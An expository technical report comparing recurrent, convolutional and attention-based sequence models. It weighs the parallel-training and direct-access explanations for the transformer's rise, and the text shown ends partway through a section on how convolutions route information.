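# Why transformers replaced recurrent and convolutional sequence models

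## Recurrent, convolutional and attention layers

A transformer is a neural network for text and other sequences. It passes information between positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the content at each position. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation. The standard network for text was then the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size memory.

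LSTMs were doing well in translation and language modelling in 2016. Google's new translation system used eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported 60% fewer errors than Google's existing phrase-based system in side-by-side human ratings of simple sentences. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) used LSTMs to cut the best single-model perplexity on a standard benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0 (lower is better; defined below). Two of the transformer's eight authors had worked on these systems, Łukasz Kaiser on the translator and Noam Shazeer on the language model.

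In August 2017 recurrent networks were still "at the core of the leading approaches" to translation, language modelling and question answering, according to *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's public announcement of the new design. Fourteen months later, *BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) omitted a full description of the transformer because its use "has become common". Within a few years nearly every large text model was a transformer. Explanations for this change differ over which property of the layers mattered, so this report describes the layers first.

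### Tokens, loss and compute

A token is the unit that a language model reads and predicts, either a whole word or a piece of one. Google's 2016 system split "Jet makers feud" into the five tokens "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". Splitting rare words this way lets a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries cover any word.

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

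$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probability. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the network gave each one, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gave equal probability to 30 words, one of them correct, at every step would have a perplexity of 30. The fall in perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 corresponds to a fall in loss from 3.94 to 3.40 per word. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split the same text into the same units. A translation model works the same way, except that each prediction also depends on the source sentence. One half of the network, the encoder, processes the source, and the other half, the decoder, generates the translation token by token.

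Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their larger model took $2.3\cdot10^{19}$ FLOPs, over three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Two models that need the same number of FLOPs can take different amounts of time to train, because a chip that performs thousands of operations at once offers little speedup when each operation has to wait for the previous one.

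Networks for text are stacks of layers, and each layer holds one vector per position. Much of the arithmetic in a layer applies to each position separately. The sequence mixer is the part that moves information between positions, and its three main kinds have been recurrence, convolution and attention.

### Recurrence

A recurrent network reads tokens in order and updates a state vector $h$ at each one. In the simplest version,

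$$h_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Rh_{t-1}+b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, and $W$, $R$ and $b$ are learned and stay the same at every step. The state has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand. Whatever the network will need later has to fit in it. And since $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, the steps have to run one after another.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train over long spans. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) explain in the technical report *Long Short-Term Memory* that the signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if the product of weight and slope stays below one, and explodes if it stays above one. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves about 0.00003 of the signal after a hundred steps. The slope of the logistic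 function never exceeds 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 gives a factor below one.

Their remedy was the LSTM, and the journal version, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), *Long Short-Term Memory*, is the usual reference for it. It adds a memory cell whose content carries over from one step to the next unchanged unless something alters it, so that the error signal can travel back through the cell without shrinking. Gates control access to the cell. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step from the current token and its own previous output. The input gate sets how much new content enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. The original had only these two. Later researchers added a forget gate, which sets how much of the old content survives, and gave the standard update

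$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot z_t$$

in which $c$ is the cell, $f$ the forget gate, $i$ the input gate, $z$ the candidate content, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

By 2015 the LSTM was a settled design. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) ran 5,400 experiments on eight variants, each with one part changed, and none improved significantly on the standard form. The forget gate was among its most important parts. The tasks were speech, handwriting and music, so the result applies to text only by analogy, but it suggests that few improvements were left to find through small changes to the LSTM.

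### Convolution

A convolutional layer computes each output from a fixed window of inputs. For text generation the window must be causal, meaning that it reaches only backwards:

$$y_t=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}W_j\,x_{t-jr}$$

Here $k$ is the width of the filter and $r$ is the dilation, the interval between the inputs it reads. The filter reads adjacent inputs when $r=1$ and every fourth input when $r=4$. The matrices $W_j$ depend on how far back an input lies but not on the words themselves. No output depends on another output of the same layer, so the layer can compute all positions in parallel during training.

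Dilation lets a convolutional network cover more inputs with the same number of layers. Ten ordinary layers with filters of width 2 cover 11 inputs. In *WaveNet*, a model of raw audio, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) doubled the dilation at each layer, from 1 to 512, so that ten layers covered 1,024 inputs. That is only 64 milliseconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second. They stacked several such blocks to reach about 300 milliseconds, and blamed the lack of longer-range coherence in the generated speech partly on that limit.

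*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) applied dilated convolutions to text with ByteNet, which read and wrote single characters. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) presented ConvS2S, which used convolutions without dilation. Six ConvS2S layers with filters of width 5 cover 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. ConvS2S and WaveNet both multiply the filter's output by a gate computed from the same window. The input can therefore switch a feature off, but it cannot change which positions the filter reads.

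### Attention

Attention began as an addition to recurrent translators. Early versions compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector, which the decoder used to produce the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for each source word instead. Before writing each word of the translation, their decoder scored every source vector for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to one, and took the weighted average of the vectors. Translation quality stayed steady on sentences of 50 words or more, while the version without attention got much worse. Recurrent layers still did all the work of combining information between words within each sentence.

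In self-attention the positions of one sequence attend to each other. Vaswani and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the position looks for, the key is what other positions match it on, and the value is what it hands over.
2. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for that pair, and the score is larger the better the two match.
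3. After division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys, a softmax turns the scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all of them. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
4. The output is the average of the values under these weights.

With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

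$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with keys of length 64 a typical undivided score is around 8 in size. A softmax over scores this large puts nearly all the weight on one position, and the gradients become tiny.

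In Uszkoreit's example, "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", a transformer can determine the meaning of "bank" in one step by giving "river" a large weight. Google's team saw this happen in their English-French model. It works because an encoder can use words on both sides of "bank". A decoder or a language model must not have access to the tokens it has to predict, so it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. With this mask, one set of matrix multiplications covers every position of a training text.

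A single average also blurs the information it combines, so Vaswani and colleagues used eight parallel attentions, called heads, in each layer. Each head uses its own projections to reduce each input vector to 64 numbers, and the layer joins the heads' results into a vector of 512 numbers.

### The rest of the transformer block

Attention is only part of a transformer layer, or block. A recurrent or convolutional model without the other parts may perform worse than a transformer even if its method of combining information across positions is just as good.

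After attention comes a feed-forward layer, a small two-layer network that processes each position by itself:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

In the 2017 base model, the feed-forward layer widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then narrows it again. Yang explains in *Lecture 5* of Stanford's course on language processing that without a nonlinear step in between, further attention layers only average the averages again. The feed-forward layer also holds most of the weights in an encoder block, about 2.1 million compared with about 1 million in the attention matrices.

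A residual connection adds the input of each part to its output, so the part only has to learn a correction and the error signal can pass back through the stack unobstructed. Deep networks depend on these connections. Wu and colleagues found that plain LSTM stacks worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight, but with residual connections they could train eight layers without trouble. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and spread, which makes training faster and steadier.

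The last part is position encoding, which attention needs because, unlike recurrence and convolution, it has no order built in. Without it, "dog" gets the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a pattern of sines and cosines that depends only on the token's position. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used learned vectors in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model.

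### Chronology

| Year | Network | Sequence mixer | Parts in common with the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | LSTM | Recurrence with gates | |
| 2014 | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's translator | Recurrence | Attention to the source sentence |
| 2016 | WaveNet (audio) | Dilated convolution | Residual connections |
| 2016 | Google's translation system | LSTM | Residual connections, attention to the source |
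| 2016 | ByteNet | Dilated convolution | Residual connections, layer normalisation, layers that act on single positions |
| 2017 | ConvS2S | Convolution without dilation | Residual connections, position encoding, attention to the source in every decoder layer |
| 2017 | Transformer | Self-attention | |
| 2018 | GPT | Self-attention to earlier tokens only | Decoder half of the transformer |
| 2018 | BERT | Self-attention in both directions | Encoder half of the transformer |

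By May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, almost every part of the transformer block was already in use in some rival model. ByteNet's blocks even included convolutions of width 1, which are closely related to the transformer's feed-forward layer; Vaswani and colleagues describe that layer as two such convolutions. But these parts were spread across different models. ByteNet had no attention, and ConvS2S kept its signals in range with careful scaling and weight normalisation instead of layer normalisation. The transformer changed how information is mixed within a sentence, replacing recurrence and convolution entirely with self-attention. Testing that change alone requires a rival with all the other parts, and the rivals published in 2017 were not built for such a test.

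GPT and BERT extended the transformer's use from translation to general language models. GPT was a stack of 12 decoder blocks trained to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books and then adapted to other tasks with small changes. Radford and colleagues preferred the transformer to recurrent networks for its "more structured memory for handling long-term dependencies". BERT learned to fill in hidden words, with 15% of the tokens selected for prediction, so it could use context on both sides.

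### The 2017 comparison of layer types

Vaswani and colleagues summarized their case for self-attention in a table. In the table, $n$ is the sequence length, $d$ is the length of the vector at each position, $k$ is the width of a convolution's filter, and $r$ is the size of the neighbourhood when attention covers only nearby positions. The notation $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth without constant factors.

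| | Self-attention | Recurrence | Convolution | Self-attention to nearby positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | $O(n^2d)$ | $O(nd^2)$ | $O(knd^2)$ | $O(rnd)$ |
| Sequential operations | $O(1)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Maximum path length | $O(1)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(\log_k n)$ | $O(n/r)$ |

Operations per layer is the total amount of arithmetic in a layer. For self-attention, it grows with the square of the sequence length, because the layer compares every position with every other. Sequential operations is the number of steps that must run one after another, however many processors are available. This measure describes training; when generating text, all these networks produce one token at a time. Maximum path length is the largest number of layers or steps a signal must cross to get from one position to another.

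The logarithmic path length in the table's convolution column holds only for dilated convolutions. Without dilation, as in ConvS2S, the path length is $O(n/k)$, the figure the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also gives for convolutional networks. The self-attention entry leaves out multiplication by the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Including it gives $O(n^2d+nd^2)$, according to the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), and the added term is often the larger one. *Analogous to Evolutionary Algorithm* (2021) puts the count at about $8d^2n+4dn^2$ FLOPs. By that count, for a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, the part that grows with the square of the length is about a twentieth of the total.

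Vaswani and colleagues concluded that self-attention takes less compute than recurrence when $n$ is smaller than $d$. An exact count raises that limit to $n=2d$, or 1,024 tokens at $d=512$, because an LSTM layer multiplies by eight $d\times d$ matrices at each step, for a total of $16d^2n$ FLOPs. This comparison leaves out the transformer's feed-forward layer, which the LSTM lacks and which adds another $16d^2n$ FLOPs.

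Kalchbrenner and colleagues had published a similar table for ByteNet eight months earlier, with somewhat different criteria. They too wanted short paths and parallel computation, but they also wanted running time to grow only linearly with length, which is true of ByteNet but not of self-attention. They also wanted the representation of the source to grow with its length. The 2017 table leaves out memory, although the layers differ there as well. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that a recurrent state keeps a constant size, while the stored keys and values grow with every token.

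### Three explanations

One explanation is that a transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel, so developers could train larger models on more text in the same time than LSTMs allowed. Another is that self-attention can retrieve any earlier token by its content in a single layer, while a recurrent network can use only what its fixed-size state has kept and a convolution reads from fixed distances. A third is that several designs would have worked about as well with the same supporting parts, tuning and compute, but the transformer came first and so received the investment that followed.

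## The view that parallel training decided it

Recurrent networks had become slow to train before the transformer appeared. In *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016) described training times rising to weeks or even months for a single network. A year later, Vaswani and colleagues trained their base transformer in 12 hours on eight GPUs, and Uszkoreit wrote that the transformer sped up training by up to a factor of ten. Vaswani and colleagues blamed the slow training of recurrent networks on recurrence itself, which rules out parallel computation within a training text.

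On the strongest version of this view, it hardly matters whether an LSTM learns as much from each token as a transformer does, because the transformer uses more of the hardware's capacity and can therefore be larger and train on more text in the same time. This advantage also grows as hardware improves, because newer chips gain most of their speed by doing more operations at once, and steps that each depend on the previous one cannot run in parallel.

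### Dependent steps in training

In the simple recurrence $h_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Rh_{t-1}+b)$, the product $Wx_t$ depends only on a known token, so a program can compute it for every position in advance. The product $Rh_{t-1}$ depends on the previous state, so the program cannot compute it until step $t-1$ has finished, even when the whole text is available.

In training, a transformer does not have to finish one position before starting the next. Its first layer works on the token vectors, which are all known, and each later layer needs only the vectors from the layer below. With a causal mask, one pass over a text gives a prediction, and an error to learn from, at every position.

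Two quantities limit how fast a computation can run: the total number of operations $A$, and the length $C$ of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. If each of $p$ processors performs one operation per unit of time, the running time $T$ satisfies

$$T\ge\max\left(\frac{A}{p},\,C\right)$$

Adding processors shrinks only the first term.

For a text of 1,024 tokens, a 4-layer LSTM computes 4 × 1,024 cells. Each cell needs the result for the previous token in its own layer and the result for the same token in the layer below. Appleyard and colleagues overlapped the layers, so that layer 2 starts on the first token while layer 1 goes on to the second. Layer 4 starts three steps after layer 1, so the LSTM still needs 1,027 steps in sequence. Each transformer layer is a short series of operations, but even if there are ten per layer, a 12-layer transformer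 needs 120 steps in sequence.

With vectors of 512 numbers, the transformer does about six times as much arithmetic in total as the LSTM. The operation counts in the previous section give about $1.0\cdot10^{11}$ FLOPs for the transformer and $1.7\cdot10^{10}$ for the LSTM. The transformer can still finish first if the chip has enough processors.

Some recurrent networks escape the long chain. In a linear recurrence

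$$h_t=\lambda_t\odot h_{t-1}+x_t$$

the multiplier $\lambda_t$ and the input $x_t$ do not depend on the state, and two steps merge into one step of the same form:

$$h_2=(\lambda_2\odot\lambda_1)\odot h_0+(\lambda_2\odot x_1+x_2)$$

A program can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This method, called the parallel scan, takes $\lceil\log_2 L\rceil$ rounds for $L$ tokens, as *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) shows with a small worked example. For 1,024 tokens, that is 10 rounds per layer. The method does not work with a $\tanh$ around each step, because two such steps cannot be merged into one.

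In *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, Martin and Cundy (2017) applied the scan to recurrent networks for text. They restricted it to networks that multiply each entry of the state by a single number at each step. With full matrices, merging two steps means multiplying two matrices. The arithmetic this requires grows with the cube of the state's size and can cancel the gain from parallelism. Even with single multipliers, the scan does about three times the arithmetic of an ordinary loop.

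| Network | Longest chain, training on 1,024 tokens | Longest chain, generating 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 4 layers | 1,027 steps | 4,096 steps |
| Linear recurrence with scan, 4 layers | About 40 rounds | 4,096 steps |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 12 layers | 12,288 layers |

The last column shows that the advantage is limited to training. When a transformer writes text, each new token is an input to the next prediction, so all 12 layers must finish before the first layer can start on the next token. The LSTM has the same constraint, so it can no longer compute its layers in a diagonal wave. Martin and Cundy note that the scan speeds up a trained network only when the whole input is known at the start. If speed after training had decided which models people used, recurrent networks would probably not have been replaced.

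### Large matrix multiplications and large batches

A GPU reaches full speed only if it performs many operations on each number it fetches from memory. *All About Rooflines*, part of the 2025 guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, calculates this for matrix multiplication. Multiplying the vectors of $B$ tokens by a $D\times F$ weight matrix takes $2BDF$ FLOPs. If $B$ is small, nearly all the memory traffic is the weights, which take $2DF$ bytes at 16 bits each, so the chip performs about $B$ FLOPs per byte. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it spends part of its time waiting for memory if the multiplication includes fewer than about 300 tokens.

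Those tokens can come from one text or from many. A transformer gets more than enough from a single text of 1,024 tokens. An LSTM's recurrent multiplication has only one row per text at each step, so it needs about 300 such texts at once, or some 300,000 tokens per chip for every weight update. However, Martin and Cundy cite an implementation, Persistent RNNs, that uses a GPU well with very small batches, provided the state has more than 500 entries.

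Small multiplications also leave processors idle. Appleyard and colleagues give the example of an LSTM with a state of 512 numbers and a batch of 64 texts. The GPU divides the multiplication into 16 blocks, but it has 24 multiprocessors, so a third of them are idle. A naive program for this LSTM reached less than 10% of the chip's peak speed. They made it 11 times as fast by merging the gates' matrices, running independent multiplications side by side, combining small operations and overlapping the layers. By the operation count for an LSTM, that is about two-thirds of peak. So recurrence alone did not leave a GPU mostly idle, at least when the batch held 64 texts and an expert wrote the code.

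Bradbury, Merity and colleagues measured how much the speedup from parallel computation depends on batch size. Their *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the QRNN, which computes its gates for all positions at once and leaves only an elementwise average to run step by step. The table shows the speed of a 320-unit QRNN layer as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's optimised LSTM layer of the same size.

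| Texts in batch | 32 tokens each | 128 tokens each | 512 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 16.9 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With 256 texts per batch, the LSTM nearly caught up. But 256 texts of 512 tokens put 131,072 tokens on one GPU for each update, and spreading the work over more GPUs multiplies that number. Vaswani and colleagues used about 25,000 source tokens per update, and as many target tokens, across all eight of their GPUs. Martin and Cundy point out that memory use grows in proportion to batch size, that each update takes longer, so the network gets fewer of them in the same time, and that large batches can make the network worse on new data. The memory limit is tightest for long texts, where a recurrent network most needs a large batch.

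For translation, the parallel argument looks weaker than its supporters suggest. Dividing 25,000 source tokens among eight GPUs gives each one about 125 sentences of 25 tokens. That is close to the table's batch of 128 short texts, where the QRNN has a 2.1-fold advantage. The result may not carry over, because the layers were small and the GPU was an older one. If it does, parallel computation across positions explains about a factor of two of Uszkoreit's order of magnitude. Uszkoreit also credits the transformer with needing less computation. The parallel argument is stronger for longer texts. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took in 2,048 tokens at a time, and an LSTM would need about 80 times as many sequential steps for a text of that length as for a 25-token sentence.

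### Other networks were parallel too

The main objection is that convolutional networks can also be trained in parallel. In the 2017 comparison of layer types, convolution and self-attention both need a constant number of sequential operations. Uszkoreit conceded that convolutional networks are much less sequential than recurrent ones, and objected only to the number of steps they need to connect distant words. Speed on parallel hardware may explain why ByteNet, ConvS2S and the transformer all became rivals to the LSTM, but it cannot explain why the transformer beat the two convolutional models.

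Recurrent networks had also found a way out by then. The QRNN uses a convolution, usually two tokens wide, to compute candidate content $z_t$ and a forget gate $f_t$ at every position. Its only recurrent operation is

$$h_t=f_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-f_t)\odot z_t$$

An LSTM computes its gates from its previous output, so every step must include a matrix multiplication. In this design, the gates depend only on the input. If the program runs the recurrence as a loop, the number of sequential steps still grows with the length of the text, but each step takes negligible computation.

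This simplification did not hurt accuracy in tests at the time. On Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of newspaper text, the QRNN reached a perplexity of 79.9, which was better than the 82.0 of an LSTM that Bradbury and colleagues trained themselves. In character-level German-English translation, the QRNN scored 19.4 and the LSTM scored 16.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, took 1.0 hours for the QRNN and 4.2 hours for the LSTM.

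*Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017) proposed a similar network, the SRU. In its revised version, the forget gate also uses the previous state, but each entry of the gate depends only on the matching entry of the state. The update is no longer linear, so the scan can't be used, but the matrix multiplications stay outside the loop. The SRU ran five to nine times as fast as Nvidia's LSTM on text classification. In character-level modeling of Wikipedia text, a 6-layer SRU scored 1.30 bits per character, compared with 1.38 for an LSTM with as many weights (lower is better).

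Neither the QRNN nor the SRU had a fair test against attention, because both translation experiments used it. The QRNN translator used attention to the source sentence. The SRU experiment replaced the feed-forward layer inside a transformer with an SRU but kept self-attention. The score rose from 27.6 to 28.3 BLEU, which suggests that recurrence can improve a model that uses attention, but not that it can work without attention.

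These networks were also less fast in practice than the figures for single layers suggest. The QRNN layer's 16-fold speedup fell to between twofold and fourfold for whole models, according to *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018), because the rest of the network also takes time. The scan added little speed at ordinary sequence lengths. Martin and Cundy found that it sped up a two-layer SRU network ninefold on sequences of 65,536 steps and 1.4 times on 4,096 steps, but slowed it down on 256.

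Supporters of the parallel explanation can answer that a model had to train in parallel to compete. This requirement ruled out the LSTM, the standard design at the time, and left attention, convolutions and simplified recurrences. The speed tables support this reply, but it concedes that something other than parallelism decided among those three.

If several designs could be trained in parallel, parallelism made some change likely but did not determine which design would benefit. This view also treats the chips of the time as part of the cause, an idea known as the hardware lottery.

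*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that transformers can simulate, and be simulated by, protocols in which many machines compute at once and exchange messages in rounds. It follows that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve tasks that recurrent networks cannot solve efficiently. On this account, a transformer uses parallel hardware for more than speed, because attention lets each position select where its information comes from. This explanation therefore rests partly on access to earlier text.

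### What parallel networks cannot compute

A short chain of dependent steps also limits what a network can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this limit precise using circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

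Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for $n$ tokens. They speculated that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. They also said the limits might help by usefully narrowing the search during training, but they had no evidence for this.

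The clearest example is tracking a changing situation. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) contrasts two cases. In the first, a text lists presses of a light switch, and the task is to determine whether the light is on at the end. The order of the presses doesn't matter, so one only needs to check whether their number is odd. This is the parity problem, which lies within TC⁰.

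Now suppose the text lists swaps among five balls and the model must say where ball 5 ends up. The order of the swaps matters, and no known method reduces the problem to counting. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it at every length. A one-layer recurrent network can solve it by storing the current arrangement, one of 120, and updating it at each swap.

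Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, like transformers, stay within TC⁰, even though they are linear recurrences that carry a state from token to token. In experiments on tracking rearrangements of five objects, transformers, S4 and Mamba all failed to learn the task with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one. When each token determined a full transition matrix, instead of one multiplier per entry of the state, the state-space model could learn the task and still be computed in parallel.

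These limits may matter only for sequences longer than those in ordinary use. Swaps can be merged in pairs, like the steps of a scan, so ten rounds of merging cover 1,024 swaps, and a 12-layer transformer may be deep enough for that. The theorem implies only that any fixed number of layers is too few once the sequence is long enough. For functions in general, *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) considers it plausible that depth must grow in proportion to the number of functions applied, but this is an open conjecture.

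No one has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different either, and *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) says the known lower bounds are far too weak to settle such questions. Even the result for parity depends on assumptions about precision. Two layers of ordinary attention can solve parity, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a constant number of bits per number must fail on long enough inputs.

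*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the main obstacle to parallelism is nonlinear recurrence rather than recurrence in general. It compares networks by the depth of the two-input circuits that can simulate them. For a text of $n$ tokens, a transformer needs depth proportional to $\log n$, which is 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. Any linear recurrence needs at most about three times the transformer's depth. A nonlinear recurrence probably needs depth proportional to $\log^2 n$, which is 256 to 400 for the same texts. The running time of methods like ParaRNN, which train nonlinear networks in parallel, also grows as $\log^2 n$.

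The linear models differ in expressive power. Mamba can solve only problems in TC⁰, while DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whose updates also mix the entries of the state, can solve problems that are probably outside it. A fixed-precision DeltaNet cannot solve parity if its update strength stays between 0 and 1, but can if the range extends to 2. If the state is a single number, each 1 in the input has to reverse its sign, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot do that.

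Experiments on two artificial tasks agreed with the theory. One task was to follow arrows through a graph. All the networks did well on graphs of up to 100 nodes, the sizes used in training, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed near-perfect on graphs of up to 300. The other task was to multiply long series of small matrices. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network learned it, and the transformer and Mamba did much worse. So the 2022 speculation was too pessimistic, because a network can be almost as parallel as a transformer and still track states that a transformer probably cannot. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that these linear networks are weaker at recall because their state has a bounded size.

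Transformers succeeded in spite of this weakness, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) offers a reason. A transformer can go back over its whole input, so it can often look up information instead of tracking it, for example by finding the sentence that last mentioned where an object was. A transformer can also write out intermediate results and read them back as input, and each written token lengthens the chain of dependent steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that this lets transformers solve problems they cannot solve in a single pass. Writing out steps would help other parallel networks too, but going back over the input depends on attention, which can reach information that a convolution or a fixed-size state cannot.

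## The view that direct access to earlier text decided it

On this view, the transformer won because attention can find any earlier position by its content in a single layer, and parallel training only made this practical. The essay *You Could've Invented Transformers* describes self-attention as "direct access" to the whole input and contrasts it with recurrent networks, which have difficulty learning what will matter later and carrying it forward in their state.

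On this view, short paths should make connections between distant words easier to learn, and lookup by content should let the network retrieve a relevant word wherever it appears in the earlier text. Dilated convolutions also have short paths, so of the two, only lookup by content could explain why the transformer beat both them and the LSTM.

### Path length and the training signal

If the state of a recurrent network is a single number, each step back in time multiplies the error signal by one factor. If the state has many entries, the factor becomes a Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every entry of the new state with respect to every entry of the old one. Over $n$ steps the signal passes through $n$ of them, as Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) set out in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*:

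$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-n}}=\prod_{i=t-n+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

In the simple recurrence $h_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Rh_{t-1}+b)$, each Jacobian is the matrix $R$ with its rows scaled by the slopes of the activation function. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible slope, which is 1 for tanh, and let $\|R\|$ be the largest factor by which $R$ can stretch a vector. If $\eta=\gamma\|R\|$ is below 1, at most $\eta^n$ of the signal survives $n$ steps. With $\eta=0.95$, at most 28% survives 25 steps, about the length of a sentence, and less than $10^{-22}$ of it survives 1,000 steps.

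The signal can explode only if $\eta$ exceeds 1, and even then it may not. Pascanu and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for explosion, which is to rescale the gradient whenever its norm passes a threshold. Vanishing is harder to fix, because the small derivative reflects a real property of the network. If $\partial h_t/\partial h_{t-n}$ is close to zero, changing the early state hardly changes the later one, so the network has in effect lost the information in the early state. Penalising large weights prevents explosions but guarantees this loss.

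An LSTM avoids this decay as long as its forget gate stays open, because the signal along the memory cell is multiplied only by the gate's value at each step. A gate at 0.99 leaves 37% of the signal after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000, while a gate at 0.999 still leaves 37% after 1,000. An LSTM can therefore learn over long distances if it has already learned to hold the right gates open. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) says that efforts to solve the decay problem have driven most of the development of recurrent designs, but argues that decay is not the only difficulty.

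Dilated convolutions have much shorter paths. With filters of width $k$ and dilations of 1, $k$, $k^2$ and so on, $L$ layers cover $k^L$ positions, so covering $n$ positions takes $\log_k n$ layers, rounded up. The table compares the networks on a text of 4,096 tokens.

| Network | Steps or layers from the first position to the last |
|---|---|
| Recurrence | 4,095 |
| Convolution of width 3, no dilation | 2,048 |
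| Dilated convolution of width 2 | 12 |
| Dilated convolution of width 3 | 8 |
| Self-attention | 1 |

Vaswani and colleagues argued from figures like these that self-attention makes distant dependencies easier to learn. The argument looks strong against recurrence but is weak against dilated convolution. Networks with residual connections train well at 12 layers, the depth of the first GPT, and if a path of eight or twelve layers were too long, deep transformers would not work either.

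### Fixed routes and chosen routes

A convolution moves information along routes that depend only on position. With filters of width 2 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, exactly one route connects two positions a given distance apart, and it follows from the distance written in binary. A signal from 13 positions back, which is 8 + 4 + 1, jumps in the layers with dilations 1, 4 and 8 and goes straight through the layer with dilation 2. A signal from 14 positions back jumps in the layers with dilations 2, 4 and 8 instead. A rule such as "the verb agrees with its subject" therefore has to work along a different route for every distance between verb and subject.

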